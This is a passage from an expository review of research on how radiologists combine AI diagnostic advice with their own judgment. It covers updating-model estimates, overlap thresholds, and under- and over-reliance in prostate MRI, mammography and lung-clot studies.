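Two invented patients show how the errors work together. Both have a disease with a base rate of 20%, and the radiologist uses the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. She follows up when the probability is above one third, a threshold that also comes from the experiment. The participants' recommendations imply that the median radiologist considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed finding, which makes follow-up worthwhile once the odds of disease exceed 1 to 2.

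The first patient has the faint shadow. The radiologist's own estimate is 30%, the AI's prediction is 40%, and the correct combined answer is 28%. She treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence with a log-likelihood ratio of 0.98. Her own log-odds are −0.85, so she ends at

0.26 × 0.98 + 0.88 × (−0.85) = −0.49,

which is a probability of about 38%. Without the AI she would have sent the patient home, and the correct answer would also have been to send the patient home. With the AI she orders a needless follow-up.

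For the second patient, her own estimate is 40%, the AI's prediction is 3%, and the correct answer is 8%. The AI's log-likelihood ratio is now −2.09 and her own log-odds are −0.41, which gives

0.26 × (−2.09) + 0.88 × (−0.41) = −0.90,

or about 29%. The advice helps, because she drops a follow-up that the patient did not need. But she still thinks disease is more than three times as likely as it is, and a more cautious radiologist who followed up anything above 20% would still have ordered the test.

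The table shows what each error would do alone.

| Reader | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist without advice | 30% | 40% |
| Correct combination | 28% | 8% |
| Automation neglect only (b = 0.26, d = 1) | 29% | 28% |
| Signal dependence neglect only (b = d = 1) | 53% | 8% |
| Both errors, estimated weights | 38% | 29% |

For the first patient, signal dependence neglect causes all the harm, and automation neglect limits it. A radiologist who neglected signal dependence but trusted the AI fully would have ended at 53%. For the second patient, automation neglect causes almost all of the shortfall. The AI's very low prediction means nearly the same for this patient as for a random one, so treating it as independent does almost no harm.

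### Comparing three models with the data

To find out which errors the radiologists made, Agarwal and colleagues needed each radiologist's opinion of the same case with and without AI advice. Only the second and third designs provide both, so the analysis covers 68 radiologists and 11,420 pairs of answers. The researchers trained a machine-learning program to predict the panel's judgment from the AI's predictions and the radiologist's unaided answers. They used its output, always for patients left out of its training, as the correct combined answer.

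They then fitted three versions of the formula. In the first, the radiologist treats the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading. In the second, she allows for what she has already concluded about the same finding. In the third, she also considers her own and the AI's assessments of the patient's other findings. Fluid around the lung, for example, could change her view of a cloudy patch inside it. Correct updating is the third version with both weights equal to 1.

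| How the radiologist treats the AI's prediction | b | d | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of her own reading | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allowing for her reading of the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allowing for all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

If a model is right, whatever it fails to explain should be noise, unrelated to the AI's prediction or to other radiologists' opinions of the case. The misfit score (the J-statistic) measures how far the leftover errors depart from this, so a lower score means a better fit. The first version fits much better than the other two (p < 0.001 for each comparison), but the data don't show whether the second or the third fits better.

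The first version also did better when the researchers included every finding the AI assessed, when they looked only at whether the radiologist considered the patient normal, and when they used a different statistical method. With every finding included, d was 1.07, so the result doesn't depend on a d below 1. A more flexible formula with curved terms gave almost the same dividing line between follow-up and no follow-up. But the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, which leaves more room for choices that favour one model.

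### Where the advice should do harm

The model also predicts when the advice should make assessments worse. Agarwal and colleagues calculated two likelihood ratios for every assessment, one treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading and one taking that reading into account, and sorted the assessments by how the two ratios compared. The effects below are changes in deviation from the panel, so negative numbers are improvements.

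| If she treats the AI as independent, she | Share of assessments | Observed effect of advice | Effect with correct updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| moves the right way, no further than she should | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| moves the right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The advice harmed the radiologists' answers in the 22.5% of assessments where the model predicts harm. Automation neglect alone could not cause this, because a version of the model with only that error predicts an improvement of 0.060 in the same group.

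The observed effects, weighted by group size, add up to almost exactly zero, consistent with the experiment's average result. Correct updating would have reduced the average deviation by about 0.08, roughly a third of its level without advice. The model with automation neglect alone predicts a reduction of about 0.05, so most of the lost improvement appears only when the model also includes signal dependence neglect.

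Even with both errors included, the model predicts an improvement of only 0.018 in the first group, where the radiologists improved by 0.095. The gap may arise partly because the sorting relies on the radiologists' unaided answers. Unusually high or low answers tend to be followed by more typical ones even without AI, so the sorting would exaggerate both the help and the harm.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested a different explanation. Radiologists can face lawsuits for missing a disease, so they may be willing to raise an estimate because of the AI but reluctant to lower one. In the extreme case, a radiologist would simply report the higher of the two probabilities. For the second invented patient, she would stay at 40% however low the AI's prediction was. But when the AI's prediction was close to zero, the real radiologists lowered their estimates on average and came closer to the panel.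 This rules out any rule under which estimates can only rise, though radiologists may still lower their estimates less readily than they raise them.

### What the estimates depend on

To do this analysis, researchers need to know what the radiologist had learned from the image before she saw the AI's advice. In many laboratory experiments on belief, researchers know what evidence people have because they supply it, for example by drawing coloured chips from a bag. Agarwal and colleagues had only the probabilities that radiologists reported. They assume that, among patients with the same disease status, these probabilities capture everything the radiologist's reading had in common with the AI's.

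This assumption could easily fail. One radiologist may give a patient a 30% probability because of a faint shadow, and another may give the same probability because the shape of the lung looks odd. If the AI's prediction is based on the shadow, it mostly repeats what the first radiologist knows but gives the second new information. The two should respond differently, but a model based only on the 30% prescribes the same response for both. The researchers use each radiologist's answers about all of the patient's findings, which reveal more about what she saw than one number does. This reduces the problem but can't remove it.

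If the assumption fails, the estimated weights could be wrong, and so could the share of the loss attributed to each error. The evidence that radiologists misused the advice would be weaker but would not disappear, because a radiologist who knows more than the number she reports should do at least as well as the simulated reader who knows only that number.

Another difficulty is that the radiologists tended to give probabilities that were too high. The "correct" answers are calibrated to the panel, so they are often lower than the radiologist's own estimate for reasons unrelated to the AI. The model treats this correction as part of the AI's evidence. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the radiologists' unaided answers with calibrated ones, the version with signal dependence neglect still fitted best by a wide margin, but the weights changed to b = 0.60 and d = 0.64. The radiologists still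 seemed to give the AI too little weight compared with a correct reader, but hardly less than they gave their own readings. The case for signal dependence neglect is therefore stronger than the case for automation neglect.

A low b is also hard to interpret when the radiologist appears to ignore dependence. A radiologist who knows that the AI used the same X-ray might discount all of its predictions by the same fraction, as a rough allowance for the overlap. She would then appear in the estimates to make both errors, even though her discount was a sensible attempt to correct for one of them. A uniform discount would still be a poor substitute for correct updating, because the AI's prediction gives her new information in some cases but not in others.

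Finally, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, the model can't show whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from false beliefs about the AI. A radiologist who believed that the software detects patterns unrelated to anything she can see would be right to treat its output as independent of her own reading. Better information about the AI might correct that belief, but it would be less help to someone who has the right facts and can't combine them.

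### How much overlap makes advice harmful?

Amin and colleagues work out how much the two opinions must overlap before advice starts to do harm. In their model, the human and the AI estimate an unknown quantity from a large pool of small, independent clues. Each has some of the clues and reports their average. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The human knows how reliable each average is but combines the two as if they shared no clues.

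Suppose the human has 10 clues and the AI has 5, of which she already has 4, so the overlap is 80%. Suppose also that what everyone knew beforehand is worth another 10 clues. On a scale where the human's average squared error is 0.500 when she works alone, combining the two opinions correctly would reduce it by 0.007, to 0.493. If she treats them as independent, she counts four clues twice, which adds 0.035 and brings the error to 0.528. Amin and colleagues prove that, for squared error and several similar measures, the effect of advice always equals the value of the AI's information to someone who uses it correctly, minus a penalty for using it badly.

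Combining the two correctly reduces the human's error so little partly because she sees only the AI's average. If the AI had shown her its one new clue separately, her error would have fallen to 0.476, more than three times the improvement she gets from the average.

In this model, advice always helps when the overlap is below one half. Above one half, advice from a weak AI makes the human less accurate, and the greater the overlap, the stronger the AI has to be before it helps. At 80% overlap, the AI in the example would need more than 12 clues to help her. But with more than 10, it would be more accurate alone than either she or the pair, so the pair is never the best choice. At two-thirds overlap, the pair would be the best choice when the AI had between 7 and 11 clues.

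According to Amin and colleagues, an AI can improve without overlapping less with the human. If it improves by extracting more clues from the same source, new and redundant clues accumulate in about the same proportion. The overlap changes if the AI gains access to another kind of information. This suggests that an AI that gets better at reading X-rays could still largely repeat what the radiologist sees. The researchers leave measuring the overlap in real tasks such as diagnosis to future work, so nobody can yet say on which side of these thresholds a given radiology product falls.

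The human in this model gives the AI's advice its full weight, unlike the radiologists in the experiment. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) adds a second quantity, trust, which measures how much weight she gives the advice. It splits her loss of accuracy into a part due to ignoring the overlap and a part due to trusting the AI too little. If she ignores the overlap entirely, a stronger AI can lower her accuracy once the overlap exceeds 1 minus half her trust. With full trust, that limit is again one half. With trust of 0.26, the weight estimated for the radiologists, it would be 0.87. This is only a rough illustration because the two models differ.

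Distrust can therefore protect people who double-count evidence. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more, without helping them see where it repeats what they already know, could make some decisions worse. It would raise the estimate for the first invented patient from 38% to 53%.

### Why good calibration is not enough

Even when a radiologist's and an AI's probabilities are both perfectly calibrated, meaning that they match how often the finding is present, it may be unclear which to follow. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn two such probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following whichever partner is more confident. They prove that any rule that doesn't in practice always follow the same partner will sometimes be less accurate than both.

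A small example, built in the same way as their proof, shows how this can happen. Take 34 patients:

| Patients | Truth | Radiologist | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | healthy | 40% | 80% |
| 4 | diseased | 40% | 100% |
| 24 | diseased | 100% | 80% |

Suppose the radiologist and the AI are both calibrated. In a group of 34 patients, the radiologist gives ten a 40% chance of being ill, and four of them are. The AI gives thirty an 80% chance, and 24 of them are ill. Each partner gives the remaining patients 100%, and all of those are ill. The six healthy patients therefore get 40% from the radiologist and 80% from the AI. In a second group of 34, the partners' numbers are swapped. Each partner alone misjudges 4 patients in one group and 6 in the other, or 10 of the 68. Following the more confident partner misjudges all 12 healthy patients, because the partner who says 80% overrules the one who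 says 40%. Averaging the two numbers gives these patients 60%, which leads to the same 12 mistakes.

Together, the partners have enough information to diagnose every patient correctly, because whenever one predicts 40% and the other predicts 80%, the patient is healthy. But neither can discover this from their own record alone. Predictions of 80% are accurate on average across all the patients who receive them, even though they are wrong for every patient the other partner rates at 40%.

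The one exception is that a partner can safely defer when the other is calibrated and completely certain, because no further information could change the answer. Being 95% sure is not enough, because when the two disagree, the more certain partner's accuracy may be far from 95%. Peng and colleagues suggest that one partner could make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious mistakes.

The theorem shows that each rule fails in some possible situation, but not how often such situations arise in a hospital. It also applies only when accuracy is scored by counting right and wrong yes-or-no answers. If the score is the squared error of a probability estimate, the average of the two estimates never does worse than the less accurate one.

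Peng and colleagues point out that successful methods of combining opinions either rely on the opinions being independent or learn from past cases how the partners' predictions relate to the correct answers. The opinions of a radiologist and an AI looking at the same image may not be independent, so combining them well requires a record of past cases. Agarwal and colleagues had such a record when they fitted the formula that outperformed the AI. The radiologists had seen fifty examples of the AI's output before they started, but to learn when to follow it, they would also have needed their own readings of those X-rays and the correct answers.

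## Rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice

To fit the updating model, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know how far each radiologist's estimate had moved. Most studies instead record whether the final diagnosis agreed with the AI's and whether each was right. Under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice, and over-reliance means accepting wrong AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, describes the ideal as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

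### One weight, both errors

A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight on average can still accept its wrong advice. Suppose an AI answers yes or no, and a yes is eight times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. The radiologist gives this evidence about a quarter of its proper weight (0.26, as in the experiment with 227 radiologists) and her own reading full weight. She follows up any patient whose chance of disease is above one third. For simplicity, assume the AI's evidence is independent of hers.

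The radiologist puts the chance of disease at 30% for a patient who is healthy. The AI wrongly flags disease, so she raises her estimate to 42% and orders a needless follow-up, which is over-reliance. For another patient, who has the disease, she puts the chance at only 10%. The AI correctly flags it, which should raise her estimate to 47%, but she raises it only to 16% and sends the patient home, which is under-reliance.

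Accepting wrong advice isn't always a mistake in reasoning. If the radiologist had given the AI's advice its full weight, she would have put the healthy patient at 77% and ordered the same follow-up. Evidence that is usually right will sometimes mislead people who use it properly, so a count of over-reliance includes some cases in which the radiologist reasoned well.

A radiologist who agrees with a wrong AI wasn't necessarily influenced by it. If both miss the same tumour, she might have missed it without the AI too, so researchers need her unaided answer to tell whether the advice changed her mind.

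The counts also depend on the diagnostic standard. In the crossover study *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), measured over-reliance fell from 15.6% to 11.4% when the researchers dropped 23 ambiguous images and kept the 27 clear ones. When they scored the clear images against an independent expert standard, all the remaining over-reliance consisted of accepting AI results that missed disease. The rule for scoring borderline images produced this pattern, and the researchers do not treat it as a finding about behaviour.

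### Eight radiologists and a prostate AI

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, asked radiologists to find clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans and recorded their answers before and after they saw the AI's. The task is hard enough that experienced radiologists often disagree. Every test patient had biopsy results, so the study did not have to rely on a panel's opinion to judge the answers.

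The AI was a neural network trained on 1,211 cases. It gave a yes-or-no answer for each patient and outlined any suspicious area, but showed no probability. The readers were eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy, most of whom described their experience with prostate MRI as advanced or expert.

In the first experiment, each radiologist read scans of 75 patients, 23 of whom had cancer. They made a diagnosis, looked at the AI's answer, and then kept or changed their own. The second experiment took place at least 30 days later and used scans of 100 patients. Of these patients, 32 had cancer and 50 had appeared in the first experiment. The radiologists saw the AI's answer from the start and gave no unaided diagnosis.

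Before the second experiment, the radiologists also received a page of feedback on the first. It showed their accuracy before and after seeing the AI's answers, the AI's accuracy, and the number of times they had corrected an error or introduced one by changing their answer. They had to answer a question about these figures before they could continue.

| | AUC | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
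|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: radiologists alone | 0.674 | 63.2% | 78.3% | 56.5% |
| First experiment: radiologists with AI | 0.701 | 66.2% | 80.4% | 59.9% |
| First experiment: AI alone | 0.730 | 69.3% | 82.6% | 63.5% |
| Second experiment: radiologists with AI | 0.732 | 69.6% | 83.2% | 63.2% |
| Second experiment: AI alone | 0.790 | 76.0% | 87.5% | 70.6% |

The AI helped the radiologists, but they did not achieve complementarity on any of these measures. In the first experiment, they scored lower than the AI, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In the second, the differences in AUC, accuracy and specificity were statistically significant. The radiologists scored higher in the second experiment than in the first, but this doesn't show that they had improved, because half the patients were new and the AI scored higher too.

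### What happened when they disagreed

In the first experiment, the average radiologist's unaided answer matched the AI's for about 52 of the 75 patients. For the other 23 or so, radiologists switched to the AI's answer only about a fifth of the time. The published counts for all eight radiologists show how much accuracy they lost by switching so rarely.

| After disagreeing with the AI | AI right | AI wrong |
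|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 29 | 8 |
| Kept their own answer | 80 | 64 |

When the AI disagreed with them, the radiologists rejected correct advice in 80 of 109 cases (73%) and accepted wrong advice in 8 of 72 (11%). They had some ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, since the AI was right in 78% of the cases where they switched but only 60% of all disagreements. However, they switched too rarely to gain much. Chen and colleagues conclude that under-reliance on the AI was the main reason the teams did worse than the AI alone.

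In 63 of the 80 cases where the radiologists rejected correct advice, they had diagnosed cancer and the AI had found none. Radiologists who kept a diagnosis of cancer after a negative AI result were right in only 16 of 79 cases, while those who kept a diagnosis of no cancer after a positive result were right in 48 of 65. About half of the AI's positive results were false alarms, so the radiologists had good reason to doubt them, but they trusted its negative results too little.

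Some of this under-reliance may have been reasonable medicine. If 16 of 79 patients had cancer, the risk in that group was about 20%, which may be high enough to justify a biopsy. Chen and colleagues note that radiologists tend to send suspicious cases for biopsy because they are anxious not to miss a cancer. This caution lowers their measured accuracy because a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy count equally as errors.

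### Feedback and earlier advice

The 50 patients who appeared in both experiments allow a fairer comparison. For these patients, the radiologists' accuracy was 62.5% without AI, 65.7% with AI in the first experiment, and 64.7% with AI in the second. The AI alone scored 70.0%. None of the performance measures differed significantly between the two ways of working with AI.

The feedback may have failed because it gave only totals. If a radiologist learns that the AI is right more often than she is, she still does not know which of today's patients it is right about. The feedback also did not convince the radiologists that the AI was good. On a five-point scale, they rated its accuracy at 2.4 after the first experiment and 2.1 after the second. They complained that the AI flagged healthy tissue and did badly in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate.

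Showing the AI's answer first seems to have made radiologists follow it more. Their final answers matched the AI's for 78.4% of patients in the second experiment, against 75.5% in the first, but the two sets of patients differed. *Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology*, a doctoral dissertation (Chen, 2025), makes a closer comparison using the 50 patients included in both experiments. When a radiologist's unaided answer had differed from the AI's, the final answer matched the AI's about 22% of the time in the first experiment and 49% in the second, averaged over the eight radiologists.

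Some of this increase probably has nothing to do with the AI. In the first experiment, radiologists had given their own answer moments before deciding whether to change it. In the second, they read the scan again at least a month later. With only two possible answers, a radiologist who reversed a borderline judgment on the second reading would seem to have followed the AI if it had disagreed with their first answer. The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeing the AI's answer first from the effect of the feedback, because both changed at once.

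The extra agreement did not make the radiologists more accurate, and Chen's analysis helps explain why. They followed the AI about as often as they should have, but for the wrong patients. In the second experiment, they sided with the AI in 49% of disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who knew how often each combination of answers turned out to be right would have done so in 53%, averaged across the radiologists.

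The ideal decision-maker's strategy depends on what one wants to maximise. To maximise accuracy, it diagnosed cancer only when the radiologist and the AI both did. In the first experiment, this would have raised accuracy to about 74%, compared with the AI's 69.3%, but lowered sensitivity to about 68%, ten points below what the radiologists achieved without help. Few hospitals would want that, so "appropriate reliance" is hard to define until someone decides how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm.

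### Pooling the teams

Chen and colleagues also combined the eight radiologists' AI-assisted answers by majority vote, using their stated confidence to break ties. In the first experiment, the vote had an accuracy of 73.3% and an AUC of 0.771, both higher than the AI's 69.3% and 0.730. A vote based on the same radiologists' unaided answers had an accuracy of 68.0%. The assisted radiologists therefore achieved complementarity as a group, though not on average as individuals. This was presumably because their separate mistakes partly cancelled out.

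This result is promising but fragile. The vote got 55 of 75 diagnoses right, and the AI got 52. The reported p-value of 0.046 overstates the evidence because it comes from repeatedly drawing samples of 400 readings, although the vote and the AI each gave only 75 answers. The study's other comparisons with the AI have the same problem. In the second experiment, the vote no longer beat the AI, scoring 75.0% to the AI's 76.0%. Also, few hospitals could spare eight radiologists for one scan.

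### Is under-reliance usually the costlier error?

Two larger studies agree that rejecting correct advice is more harmful than accepting wrong advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 people from ten countries looked for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Some were radiologists, and others were trainees or doctors from other fields. Everyone read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and marks on the image. In Germany, the researchers also asked participants to think aloud and tracked their eye movements.

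Rejecting correct advice harmed performance more than accepting wrong advice did, and was associated with high uncertainty, perhaps because unsure readers may also be poor judges of whether the advice is right. Adding marks to the image reduced such rejections, particularly for difficult cases with bleeding. The participants' average age was 28.5, so these results may apply more to doctors early in their careers than to experienced radiologists.

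*Calibrating Reliance* reports experiments with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy. As in the first prostate experiment, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Advice raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Participants rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and rejecting correct advice did more harm to accuracy.

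Part of the explanation is that a mostly accurate AI gives far more correct advice than wrong advice. If it is right 90% of the time, even people who reject correct and wrong advice equally often will reject nine correct pieces for each wrong one. These studies therefore describe the overall loss of accuracy when the AI is usually right, not what happens to the patients about whom it is wrong.

### Mammograms the AI got wrong

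In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment on how AI suggestions affect radiologists' BI-RADS ratings, the standard categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Dratsch told Imaging Technology News (2023) that the AI's judgments had adversely affected even highly experienced radiologists, though less than their junior colleagues. His group planned to track radiologists' eyes next to learn how they reach their decisions (Medical Xpress, 2023).

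In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers from England's public breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system, while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI gave regions a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or more.

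The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. In 14 of the 60 cases, the AI had failed to mark a cancer, and in another 14 it had marked something on a healthy woman's mammogram. It had correctly marked the cancer in 26 cases and correctly marked nothing in six. The correct diagnoses came from pathology results or three years of follow-up.

For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of these cancers alone and five or six with the AI.

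News reports have described this drop differently. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, wrote that unassisted radiologists had "a 32 percent higher sensitivity rate". The difference is 32 percentage points, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* correctly states. In relative terms, the readers' sensitivity was 45% lower with assistance than without it, which means their unassisted sensitivity was 82% higher.

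On healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers unexpectedly made fewer false alarms with AI than without it, and their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. This may be because many of the marks had low scores. On one normal mammogram, the AI had marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall without AI, but only two did so with it. A reader who is worried about a shadow may find a score of 10 reassuring, even though the mark counts as a false alarm in the study.

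Both changes could also reflect a general reluctance to recall women in the second round, since recalling fewer women lowers sensitivity and raises specificity whatever the AI shows. The AI readings always came second, so the study can't rule this out as a partial explanation. But this reluctance would have to be very large to account for a 32-point drop on its own.

### Did the readers look less carefully?

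In the eye-tracking data, the readers appeared to search slightly differently when the AI was wrong. When it had missed a cancer, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. On its false alarms, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues interpret the first result as less effort spent searching and the second as a quicker, more superficial look. They found no such changes when the AI was right.

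These differences of about 6% and 4% are much smaller than the fall in sensitivity. Many readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. The lack of a mark is less informative than it appears, since the reader can't tell whether the AI scored the area 0 or 9.

Another eye-tracking study suggests that the same behaviour can be useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Technology Networks reported that they read cases faster when the AI's score was low. Concentrating on areas the AI flags saves effort when the AI is right, but it raises the risk that the reader will overlook a tumour the AI has missed.

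In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that good advice could worsen decisions by discouraging people from gathering more information. They have no data on radiologists. In their model, a perfectly rational person receives advice, decides how much effort to put into gathering more information, and then acts. They judge the quality of her final decision as a patient would, without subtracting her effort.

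Suppose, for example, that half of a group of patients have a disease. A careful search of a scan always shows whether the patient has it, but the radiologist will make that effort only if it raises her chance of a correct diagnosis by more than 20 percentage points. Without AI, she would be right only half the time if she guessed, so she searches every scan and gets every diagnosis right. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, searching would improve her accuracy by only 15 percentage points, so she accepts the AI's answers instead. She prefers this outcome because it saves her effort, but 15% of the patients now get a wrong diagnosis.

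In this example, a search takes the same effort however sure she already is. *Does AI Help or Harm?* assumes instead that the effort depends on how much uncertainty the search removes, so checking a nearly settled question takes little effort. Under that assumption, advice can lower the average quality of decisions only when there are three or more possibilities, not just two, such as disease or no disease. The advice may make her sure enough to stop searching, even though she would have found something that changed her decision.

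It is unclear which version fits mammography better. The decision to recall a woman is a yes or no, but the reader is searching many places for many kinds of abnormality. The reader may also have to inspect the whole image however confident the AI has made her, in which case the effort of searching would be nearly fixed. The theory shows that reduced search need not come from laziness or misplaced trust. It also concerns averages over all the advice a person receives, so the drop in sensitivity on 14 cancers chosen because the AI had missed them neither confirms nor contradicts it.

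### Five years of overrides in a hospital system

In a hospital, nobody plants errors and the radiologist is responsible for a real patient. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, the observational study of AI for detecting lung clots, covered 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists. The hospital system introduced the software at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022, and the data run to August 2024.

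The software gives a yes or no for each scan. A yes moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list and brings up a bright orange alert, with a heatmap showing where the clot may be. A no leaves the scan in its place with a grey marker.

Radiologists rejected 16% of the AI's positive results for clots but only 3% of its negative ones. Negative results are probably much more common, so rejected positives were not necessarily the majority of overrides. If the AI flagged 150 of every 1,000 scans, for example, radiologists would reject about 24 positive results and 26 negative ones.

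In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive answers. This fell to 12% by the second year and then levelled off. They rejected 2% to 3% of its negative answers throughout. These figures are averages, and even after five years some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive answers while others accepted nearly all of them.

The falling rejection rate may mean that radiologists learned that the alarms were usually right, or that they stopped checking them properly. The researchers say their data fit both explanations. The interface also improved during the period, which could have made the software's findings easier to verify.

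Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how many alarms were false. If a quarter were false, radiologists who rejected 12% of all alarms must have accepted more than half of the false ones. If only 6% were false, at least half of the rejections were mistakes. A 12% rejection rate can therefore reflect serious over-reliance or under-reliance on the AI.

Later scans provide some evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had been read with AI, 1,375 had another within 30 days. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan and the AI had not, both found no clot on 54% of the later scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the clot may have cleared. When the radiologist had rejected an alarm from the AI, the same disagreement never recurred on the later scan. Doctors had reasons for rescanning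 these patients and not others, so the results may not apply to overrides in general.

The 97% agreement on negative scans doesn't prove that radiologists deferred to the AI either. Most of these patients probably had no clot, and radiologists would have cleared them without AI. Unlike the prostate study, the hospital records don't include radiologists' unaided readings of the same scans, so they can't show how often the AI changed a radiologist's reading.

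### Why the studies point in different directions

The studies that found mostly under-reliance and those that found mostly over-reliance asked different questions of different systems.

| Study | What the AI showed | Cases the AI got wrong | AI errors added on purpose | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, Chen and colleagues | Yes or no, with outlines | 31% and 24% | No | Reader study |
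| Mammography, Taib and colleagues | Marks with scores | 47% | Yes | Reader study |
| Lung clots, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* | Yes or no, with an alert and heatmap | Unknown | No | Hospital care |

Adding errors on purpose is a good way to study the effects of wrong advice, because ordinary samples contain too few errors. But the result applies only to cases in which the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI misses 100 of every 1,000 cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those 100 falls by 32 percentage points because the AI did not mark them. Readers would find 32 fewer cancers. If the AI's marks helped them find an extra 4% of the other 900, they would find 36 more, a net gain of four despite severe over-reliance.

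A test set full of AI errors could also make readers trust the AI less than they would at work, if they notice how often it is wrong. The experiment would then understate the harm. Readers who expect the AI to be as good as advertised may not notice within 60 cases, particularly if nobody tells them the correct answers.

Reliance is easiest to define when the advice is a label such as "yes", because the label is right or wrong and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. In the experiment with 227 radiologists, the AI gave probabilities, and a prediction of 40% for a healthy patient can be called correct or wrong only after someone chooses a cut-off. The mammography system falls between a label and a probability because it shows only scores of 10 or more. Its "false-positive" advice may therefore have reassured radiologists, and what the study counts as sensible rejection of wrong advice may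 partly have been acceptance of a low score.

The prostate radiologists also had to give a diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer, while the mammography readers saw its marks as they read. People may be reluctant to withdraw a diagnosis they have just stated. This could explain why the prostate radiologists resisted the AI's negative answers almost as strongly as its positive ones, while the mammography readers seem to have taken an unmarked image as reassurance.

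Two thirds of the mammograms in the British study showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Readers who expect many cancers may recall women they would normally clear.

One week after the British results appeared, the same journal published a study from real practice. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reported that general radiologists found significantly more cancers with an AI-supported workflow, bringing them close to the level of breast specialists. The two studies are compatible, because an overall detection rate can rise even while readers miss more of the cancers that the AI fails to mark. A commentary, AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, nevertheless presents them as pointing in opposite directions.

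## Why the same advice helps one radiologist and harms another

In the experiment with 227 radiologists, 48% did better on the two main findings with the AI's advice. That figure alone doesn't show that the advice affects people differently, because about half would have scored slightly better by luck even if it had no real effect on anyone. So researchers have to separate real differences between radiologists from chance, and then find something that predicts who will gain.

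### How much weight each radiologist gives the AI

Agarwal and colleagues' updating model gives weight b to the AI's evidence and weight d to the radiologist's own reading. When they estimated these weights for individual radiologists, both varied from person to person but centred close to the pooled estimates of 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. Using the individual weights instead of the pooled ones led to similar conclusions.

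The researchers plot the two weights separately, so the plot doesn't show how many radiologists gave the AI's prediction more weight than their own. The estimates also assume that all radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. If some radiologists allow for the overlap between the two better than others, the estimates can't show it directly.

Giving the AI more weight can make a radiologist more accurate on one patient and less accurate on another. The two invented patients from the discussion of the updating model had correct probabilities of 28% and 8%. With d at 0.88, a radiologist who gives the AI a weight b of 0.1 would estimate 34% and 36%, while one with a b of 0.5 would estimate 44% and 20%. The more trusting radiologist does worse on the first patient, where the AI mostly repeats what she has already seen, and much better on the second. Which of the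 two gains more overall depends on the mix of patients.

We therefore can't tell who benefits from the AI just by knowing who follows it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, the hospital study of lung clots, found that female radiologists were 6 percentage points less likely than male radiologists to override the AI. The study had no unaided readings for comparison, so it can't show whether this made the women's diagnoses better or worse.

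### Experience and skill as predictors

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues looked for traits that predict which radiologists gain from AI. They used 140 of the experiment's radiologists and all fifteen findings for which the AI gave a prediction. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's average probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. A radiologist's gain was her average error without AI minus her average error with it.

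A measured gain is partly luck, because each radiologist read only a few dozen cases. Yu and colleagues estimated the amount of luck from how much each radiologist's results varied between cases, and subtracted it from the observed spread of gains. They then moved each radiologist's gain towards the group average, moving the noisiest results furthest. For example, if luck and real differences contributed equally to the spread, a measured gain 2 points above average would be adjusted to 1 point above.

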